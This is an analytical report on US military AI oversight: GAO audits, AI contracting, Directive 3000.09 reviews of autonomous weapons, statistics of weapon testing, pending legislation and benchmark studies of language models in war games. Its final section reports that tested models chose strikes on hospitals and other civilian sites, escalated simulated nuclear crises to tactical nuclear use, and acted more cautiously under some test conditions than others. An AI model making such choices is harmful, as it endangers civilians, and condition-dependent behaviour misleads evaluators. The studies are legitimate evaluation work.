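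Parts of the department also need each other's help, which the working council was meant to provide, but the council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials said the responsible division had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a contribution to government-wide guidance on AI risk. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate work on the 2022 plan, and the Air Force had trouble learning what others did while it built its own oversight structure. Even after meetings resumed, the council had no charter defining members' responsibilities or how often to meet.

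As of April 2026, CDAO's records showed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts as incomplete, almost four years after the plan was published. This count is hard to interpret because the efforts vary in difficulty. One of the first efforts the department completed was for each component to name or hire a responsible AI lead, which is much easier than building a method for monitoring models in the field. If the remaining 29 are the hard ones, the department has done well under half of the work.

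### The recommendations and the Pentagon's reply

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email. Eight days after publication it had carried out neither, a GAO representative confirmed to NPR, which is unsurprising after so short a time. It is more significant that CDAO had already told the auditors it was unlikely to hire anyone.

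The Pentagon's record on GAO's earlier advice is mixed. In 2022 GAO recommended regular reviews of the department's AI strategy. CDAO arranged for annual reviews in guidance it shared in March 2024, and GAO accepted that this met the recommendation. But a recommendation from the same period, to define which organisations handle which parts of AI collaboration, was still open in May 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills, and recommended that it set a timeline for doing so. That recommendation was also still open in May 2026. In October 2026 GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on both open recommendations.

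The recommendations are modest. A charter and seven more staff would help offices interpret the tenets but wouldn't require any project to follow them. GAO could have recommended turning the tenets into an instruction, which would at least have given later auditors a rule to enforce.

The Pentagon has meanwhile begun to use the term differently. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 defines responsible AI as using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. (A later section covers the dispute with Anthropic over such limits.) The 2021 memo dealt instead with what the department itself must do to make its AI trustworthy. In a speech in January, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger to national security than "imperfect alignment". He also told CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so CDAO may revise the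 tenets before the department has finished implementing them.

### What officials can and cannot tell an auditor

A survey like GAO's can show whether an office followed a process, or at least whether someone who works there believes it did, but not whether a model works. An office could truthfully report an oversight board, suitable requirements and a monitoring plan for a system that mistakes buses for tanks, while an office unaware of the tenets could have built an accurate one. To tell the two systems apart, an auditor would need test results from realistic conditions, and the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing has lost half its staff.

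GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had drawn them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65%. GAO collected the answers between 12 June and 14 August 2025, so the survey closed on the day of the memo that moved CDAO and five months before the "AI-first" strategy. GAO updated its descriptions of the projects until March 2026, but the survey answers cannot show whether practice has since become better or worse. The findings about the council, the vacancies and the unfinished plan are firmer, since they concern the whole department and came from the office with the most reason to play them down.

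The Pentagon had earlier tried questioning suppliers instead, with the Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 worksheets. As described in the previous section, the answers had gaps and the department was poorly equipped to check them.

Suppliers know how their models work but have commercial reasons not to disclose this. Officials have less reason to withhold information about a company's product, but as the Air Force's response to GAO shows, they may not have been told much about it. Asking both the same questions would expose contradictions, but it wouldn't uncover information missing from both sets of answers.

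The unit has since taken the guidelines behind the worksheets offline, but much of the approach survives in CDAO's 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit. According to FedTech's *Building Responsible AI for Agencies* (2025), the toolkit builds on both the guidelines and the worksheets, and helps developers show their leaders that a system is responsible. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst whom FedTech interviewed, values it as a structured way to vet systems and document the choices behind them. That documentation will give later auditors more to work with, but the answers in it may still be untrue, and the Responsible AI Division, which has three people, is unlikely to check them.

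### What the contracts show

GAO has also examined how the government buys AI, a subject on which it can read contracts as well as interview people. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. After learning what 13 private companies considered when buying AI, GAO made four recommendations. It said that CDAO and the department's acquisition offices should write general guidance, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force should each then write their own, according to Airforce Technology's *US DoD must have guidance for AI acquisition process*. Three years later, Lugo and Davis still found gaps in the guidance for buying software.

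GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 purchases at four agencies: the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the four Pentagon cases with the department's help from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. This sample is also too small to generalise from, and GAO did not test any of the products, but the auditors could check whether each contract contained a testing clause.

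Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. They later found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries that the development method depended on, because the contracts lacked clear requirements. They were adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding the next contracts.

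This complicates the previous section's favourable account of the Army exercises, where flexible goals helped the developers. Both accounts can be right, because a team can leave the design open and still state how often a model may miss a vehicle or flag the wrong one. The officials themselves said that Maven's early managers had left out more than they needed to in order to move quickly. Because the early contracts did not state a required level of performance, nobody could have audited the suppliers against one.

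Officials at all four agencies, and Department of Commerce officials whom GAO also interviewed, found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, said that no well-defined universal tests exist because AI services vary so much. Under White House guidance of April 2025, buyers should try a product before awarding the contract. Their independent evaluations should use data that the supplier cannot see and that resemble what the system will encounter in use. This guards against a supplier tuning its model to the test, but a military buyer may have few realistic data for a future war.

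Buying quickly can leave an agency unable to require tests later. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, needed a tool to help communities plan for hazards and could not meet its deadlines with a new contract. It ordered the tool under an existing contract, whose terms did not let it require the supplier to run tests after the award. The tool writes parts of planning documents, so the stakes were fairly low, but a military programme office in a hurry could also give up later tests to save time.

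A test before purchase also covers only part of what the government is buying. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, and officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems said the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than that of the algorithm. If they are right, an auditor should spend at least as much time on how a supplier retrains and repairs its model as on the version it first delivered.

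Every agency was short of expertise. Officials wanted data scientists and software engineers to help define requirements, judge bids and check performance afterwards. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help decide benefits claims struggled even to set criteria for choosing between suppliers. A buyer without this expertise may receive accurate test results and not know whether they show good performance.

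**Data rights** caused problems that officials noticed only after signing contracts. FEMA bought software that assesses disaster damage but could not share its outputs with other federal and state agencies because it had not secured the rights at the start. The Maven team held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers to work out which rights it needed to keep future competition possible, and its officials still wanted more training afterwards. Several experienced officials advised prioritising ownership of the data over ownership of the algorithm. This seems sensible from an auditor's point of view, because a government that keeps its own data can at least use them to test the next version or a rival's product.

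The Army's XM-30 infantry combat vehicle shows that it is easier to refuse a supplier early. One proposal for AI that helps the crew find targets would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet, on top of the vehicles themselves. No unit yet depended on the software, so the Army was able to reject the proposal and begin looking for cheaper licences.

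None of the four agencies was systematically recording what it learned from such purchases, because their policies did not require it. A Pentagon office buying its first targeting system could therefore repeat Maven's mistake about requirements without having heard of it. GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies, and they agreed.

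## Reviewing and testing autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The responsible AI tenets do not bind programme managers, but Directive 3000.09 sets binding rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January. Both versions aim to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, or does more collateral damage than the law of war allows. Neither bans autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some news reports have claimed otherwise.

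### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. The weapon may do almost everything else, including finding and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and steering the missile. An autonomous weapon, once activated, also selects the target. If a person can watch and stop it, the directive still classes it as autonomous but calls it "operator-supervised".

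Whether a weapon is working autonomously depends largely on how narrowly the operator describes the target. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone sent to destroy any T-72 it finds in a valley is working as an autonomous weapon. If the operator sends the same drone after three particular T-72s at a crossroads, it is working as a semi-autonomous one. A weapon designed to do both needs the stricter review.

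"Fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to a target after launch, count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker, once switched on, will detect only the targets they chose. An inspector therefore couldn't classify such a missile by examining the missile alone. The Ukrainian module that finishes a drone's attack after jamming would probably also be semi-autonomous under US rules, provided that the pilot had already chosen the target.

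Maven, the main US targeting platform, probably falls outside the directive, because the directive covers weapon systems and Maven recommends targets to people who then use separate weapons. Maven would therefore not need the Pentagon's strictest review of AI, while a single new drone may need it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

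### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate them. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Scharre (2023), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that this phrase survived the 2023 revision unchanged and has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. (British and Australian policies use other wording for human control.)

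The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive's requirement for human judgment obliges a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. It adds that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", someone who approves each attack.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, republished by NDTV). Bloomberg had seen a revised US targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor it. It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The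 official may have described current practice accurately, but commanders could change that practice without breaking the directive.

There is a decent case for leaving the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot approve every shot, but the operator of a drone hunting vehicles near a town may have time to approve each strike. A fixed rule would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the drone. However, the vagueness leaves an auditor unable to tell what would violate the requirement. The 2023 text helps a little by requiring technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It doesn't identify those personnel, and they probably don't include anyone outside the department.

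### Two reviews and the ways around them

An autonomous weapon that requires senior review needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition signs off in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that earlier research does not need this approval.

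At the first review, the officials examine the weapon's design and plans. They must verify, for example, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. By the second review, tests under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, must have assessed the weapon's reliability. Developers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its data, surroundings or use.

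Many weapons are exempt from review by these officials. They include semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided these systems fire at objects and not people. The classic example is the Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since the 1980s to shoot down missiles. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

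The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows how the 2023 revision changed this and several other points:

| Matter | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training should achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
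| Exemption for supervised defence | Bases and platforms with people on them | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver | Everything except the legal review | No exception for the legal review |
| Changes after initial operational testing | Retesting of any change | "Appropriate" retesting of any change |

The change to the waiver may have little effect, although it looks alarming. A separate paragraph still requires the military departments to have lawyers review every such weapon, and the waiver clause doesn't mention that paragraph. A waiver would seem to excuse the senior officials from confirming that the review took place, but not the lawyers from doing it.

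The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles may matter more. Automatic defences were easy to justify when a crew's lives depended on them, but the 2023 text extends the same exemption to a gun that protects a boat with no one aboard.

A service may ask a working group set up by the directive whether its weapon needs senior review, but it doesn't have to. If officials decide that a weapon is exempt, the department's purchasing guidance is supposed to require them to record that decision, both before development and before fielding. An auditor should ask for these records first, since they would show how many weapons avoided the review and on what grounds.

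The public has almost no information about how often the reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report which found that, seven years after the directive began, no weapon was "known to have gone through" the senior review. Perhaps every weapon fitted an exemption, or perhaps no programme had got far enough to need one. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

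Congress has since required the secretary of defense to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each report must list the weapons that senior officials approved and those that received a waiver, with dates, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The defence act for 2026 also requires the department to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, identify the weapon, explain the reason and give the expected duration, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These duties let legislators count approvals and waivers but don't entitle them to the test results behind an approval, and the public may never see the lists.

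### What "sufficient confidence" costs

Scharre called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". The Arms Control Association said the revision as a whole may make autonomous weapons easier to field, because it gives developers a clearer account of the steps to approval.

But no test can ensure that a weapon will work, so the new wording is arguably more honest, though the directive's chapter on testing still uses "ensure". The larger problem is that the directive gives no numbers. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

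To see what a threshold would require, suppose that a weapon has the same probability *p* of attacking something it should not in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that result would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

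| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | More than 8 years |

A programme office could afford 300 trials of a cheap drone, enough to support a failure rate below 1% if there were no failures. With one failure, it would need roughly 475 trials to support the same claim. In a campaign the size of the one against Iran, with 13,000 targets, a 1% failure rate would mean 130 unintended engagements. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one or two, but testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support it.

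These figures assume that the weapon used in war runs the same software as the one tested. Strictly, the count restarts whenever developers retrain the model, because the earlier trials measured different software. Those trials still provide some evidence if the change was small, but how much is a matter of judgment. On the 90-day cycle of the Maven exercises, testers would have to run more than 330 trials a day to reach 30,000 before the next version arrived. The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This requirement is sensible because an army wants to correct faults quickly, but each reprogramming weakens the evidence that justified fielding the weapon.

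New terrain has a similar effect. Suppose a weapon that would never fail in the desert passes 300 trials there, but fails in one out of five attacks in jungle. If a tenth of its missions take place in jungle, its overall failure rate is 2%, twice the bound that the testers reported. Maven's reported drop in performance between Afghanistan and the Philippines suggests that such differences are realistic. Testers would ideally run 300 trials for each type of terrain, and again for snow, dust and night. The trials also need to be independent, which 300 flights over the same ten vehicles on the same afternoon are not. If each vehicle always produces the same result, the testers effectively have only ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

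An adapting enemy undermines the calculation even more, because the calculation is valid only if failures occur by chance. Once an opponent finds a decoy that makes the weapon attack a bus, they can use it every time, and the failure rate in those attacks may approach 100%. More trials against old decoys would not reveal this weakness. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", which in practice means paying a skilled team to keep looking for tricks. If the team finds none, that is useful evidence, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

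Testers can also run 30,000 simulated attacks overnight, but the bound then applies to failures in the simulator, and they still need live trials to check that the simulator matches real conditions. Engineers can limit the harm from a failure by confining the weapon to a small area for a few minutes, as the directive requires when a commander sets such limits. A weapon that fails once in a hundred attacks is much less dangerous over open sea than in a city. For the next few years, confinement is probably the more realistic way to make autonomous weapons acceptable, and auditors can more easily check whether a weapon stayed within its limits.

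### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

The law of war provides a separate check that predates the directive. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 applies this requirement to the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so even weapons exempt from senior review should receive a legal review.

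Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target at all. They can answer all three questions about a rifle from its design. For an autonomous weapon, the third answer depends on how well software distinguishes a tank from a bus in particular surroundings, so the lawyers' opinion can be no better than the test results they rely on. They judge the weapon in its intended use, and cannot say in advance whether a particular strike will be lawful, because that depends on what the commander knew and who was nearby.

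If lawyers approve a drone for attacking mobile radars in open desert and an update later adds supply trucks to its target list, the drone clearly needs a new legal review. It is less clear whether it needs one when an update only retrains the image-recognition model on new pictures, because the directive doesn't define how large a software change must be to count as a "modification" that requires legal review. Reviewing every retraining would overwhelm the lawyers, but if they review none, units will end up using software the lawyers never approved. The directive is clearer about senior review, which officials must repeat if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take the weapon substantially outside the earlier approval.

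A workable compromise would be to attach conditions to the approval, such as permitted targets and surroundings and a maximum error rate on a fixed test, and to require a new review when a version of the system breaches them. Brundage and colleagues propose much the same for civilian audits.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up these reviews. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, and they must use each other's test results. Approvers will issue interim permissions when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

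Commanders have good reason to treat delay as dangerous, because drones were killing soldiers while paperwork was being processed. Repeating an identical test is also wasteful. But when software has been retrained, officials may be unable to tell whether the change is material without running the tests the memo is meant to let them skip. Many counter-drone weapons would presumably qualify for the exemption for supervised defence, which would leave the legal and safety reviews as the main checks before use.

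### Fewer testers and colliding boats

The directive assigns much of the oversight of testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the services that buy weapons. The director sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether the results are good enough. After a weapon is fielded, the director also decides what data military units must collect and how much further testing the weapon needs when its operating state changes.

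In May 2025 Hegseth cut this office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant, non-essential functions that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that an office this small might not be able to oversee critical programmes adequately. Toh and Ayoub make a similar criticism, and add that the Pentagon has also sharply cut back its efforts to assess the risk of harm to civilians. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

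Hegseth's complaint about redundancy has some basis, since each service has its own testers and the director's staff mostly oversee them. But a service that has spent years on a weapon wants to field it, and Congress created the office because it did not trust the services to judge their own products. The cut also came as the work was growing. When a weapon gets new software every few months, someone has to decide each time whether the old test results still hold, rather than relying on one big test before fielding, as with a missile.

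Two incidents in the Navy's drone-boat programme, which Reuters reported in August 2025, show the kinds of failure that tests can catch. During a trial off California, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix its software, a second boat struck it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both incidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

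The collisions support the warning by Brundage and colleagues that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. A tester who examined only one supplier's product might have missed the problem. The directive might not have helped either, since it doesn't apply to unarmed vessels. The collisions don't show that testing failed, because trials exist to find such faults. They also don't give a failure rate, because the number of successful runs isn't public.

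### From $225 million to $55 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command, took over Replicator, a Biden-era project that aimed to produce thousands of cheap drones. In January 2026 the group helped launch a $100 million contest for software that lets commanders direct swarms. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful team plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken orders into instructions for machines.

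The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225 million in 2026 to about $55 billion in 2027, more than 240 times as much. Senator Joni Ernst cited these figures at a hearing on 19 May, as The Cipher Brief reported, and said the department was linking AI targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The group may not get the full sum, because the committees' defence policy bills leave out $350 billion of the administration's wider request. Emil Michael, the research under secretary, has suggested that if the money does not arrive, the department might favour cheaper autonomous weapons over more "exquisite" ones, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

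When Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping pace, Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing enemy capabilities and lessons from the war with Iran. He wants policy to recognise different levels of risk and to change more often. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He has a point, since nobody could convene a meeting in that time and such a weapon doesn't obviously fit the exemption for local defence. But the example is a poor guide to drones that hunt vehicles on land, where mistakes are more likely to kill civilians.

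In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. He also asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days. The deadline for the directive fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The defence committees may know more, because the secretary must notify them within 30 days of any change and explain it. If the Pentagon starts revising the directive every year, auditors will have to establish which version applied when officials approved a particular weapon.

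Hegseth has reorganised the procurement of autonomous weapons faster than he has changed the rules that govern them. In July he created the post of manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The target date for the command is 1 October 2027.

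National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects the new manager to influence testing priorities, and lists a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers in the unit that will use a weapon learn quickly what soldiers need. But if that unit also has orders to deploy autonomous weapons fast, its testers will find it hard to fail one. The independent office may no longer have the staff to check their work.

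### The 2027 defence bill

Congress's annual defence policy bill for 2027 could turn parts of the directive into law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026 (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9 on 12 June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*).

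The Senate committee took most of its language on autonomous weapons from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted it, perhaps because it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association describes these main provisions:

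- The senior review would become a legal requirement, so a secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive.
- Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control.
- Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody could use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

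The requirement to keep records would help investigators most, because they could compare what the weapon detected with what was there, which they can't do from fragments and satellite images. It may not be possible to record a neural network's "logic" in full, but even a log of the sensor data, the software version and the confidence score would be a large improvement. The repository of near misses would help testers too, because fielded weapons encounter far more situations than any test range can offer. However, senators would make the test office responsible for checking that weapons are robust, and the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

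The bill would keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that humans must have "ultimate" responsibility for the use of force. It would not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, from a separate bill, to ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets.

The House committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover the development, testing, purchase and use of AI across the whole department, so it would be broader than a repository for weapons and would presumably include Maven. The House bill would also create a framework for deploying new AI models faster.

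The two versions also differ on data rights. Both would give the government broad default rights to technical data, but the Senate version would limit these to noncommercial products, as Field (2026) explains in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate's wording would probably do little to help an auditor of Maven, which the Pentagon buys as a commercial product. Another proposal would make the Pentagon report other transaction agreements publicly, as it does ordinary contracts, which would show what it bought but not whether the product works.

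The Senate bill would also authorise a command for autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests. In early October the National Law Review noted that only the Senate version included this command and that its place in the final bill was uncertain. The same month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include robust limits on AI. Both chambers have to agree on one text and the president has to sign it, usually in December. At the start of that month, the provisions on autonomous weapons and incident reporting were therefore still best treated as proposals.

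## What tests of language models show about military use

Like Maven, a language model that drafts a plan of attack probably falls outside Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon has been buying models for that kind of work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists planning, targeting and combining intelligence among the purposes of the prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Under an earlier award, Thunderforge, Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril set out to build software that drafts operations plans and tests them in simulated wargames.

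GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had a million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By July 2026 users had built more than 100,000 custom agents on it (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). On 31 August officials announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In September more than 2 million people used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

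Much of this is presumably office work, though that can matter for oversight. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the portal to write some of the documents that legislators rely on to supervise the department. The Pentagon also wants to use the portal closer to the fighting. In May it started a 180-day pilot that places specialists in operational units to support battlefield decisions, as Collins (2026) reported in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*.

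### Ninety simulated air wars

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose lawful targets. The makers of all three models had Pentagon contracts. In each simulation, six invented countries fight an air war, and one model makes the decisions for all six. On each of 14 turns, the model reads a summary of events, writes out its reasoning and picks up to three actions per country from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions are diplomacy, cyber operations and other steps short of a strike. The other fifteen are strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

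Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian sites, which break the rule of distinction, and strikes on dual-use sites, which may be lawful depending on the military advantage and expected harm. Drinkall measured moral risk by giving each of these targets an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

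| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12 | 23 |

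These counts are out of 252 choices per simulation, because six countries each take three actions on each of 14 turns. Choosing from the menu at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes. So all three models avoided hospitals and refugee camps most of the time. That is only mildly reassuring, because even one proposal per war to bomb a hospital would be unacceptable from a staff officer.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a legal and moral risk profile. The evidence gives this some support, but not much. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini, and the models hardly differed in how often they hit dual-use sites. The region made little difference. The rise in expected casualties is probably more useful to a tester, because it appeared in all three models. A planning assistant that staff consult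 throughout a campaign may behave worse in the second week than it did in a test of single questions.

The design also biases the results. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options are strikes may encourage aggression, and there is no human baseline to show what officers would have chosen. The fixed labels make scoring easy but leave out some of the judgment that the law requires. The study always counts a commercial airport as civilian, but in a real war its military use could make it a lawful target.

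*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945, each annotated by experts in military law. The best closed models mostly complied with the law, but the rate of legal violations among small models approached 70%. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed part of the intelligence from the scenarios, and when they compressed the models by storing each parameter in four bits. These results matter because a vehicle or drone without a link to a data centre can run only a small or compressed model. A good result for the full model in a data centre is therefore weak evidence of how a compressed version would perform in a vehicle.

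### The same model in three nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national-security experts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose their actions at the same time, and each announced an intention that it did not have to follow.

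In 95% of the games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing and does not mean that anyone fired a weapon. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

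GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of each scenario, but a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have reported that the model was cautious.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. Several of them work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country, the wording and the order of the answer options, and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nuclear use alone in under 2%.

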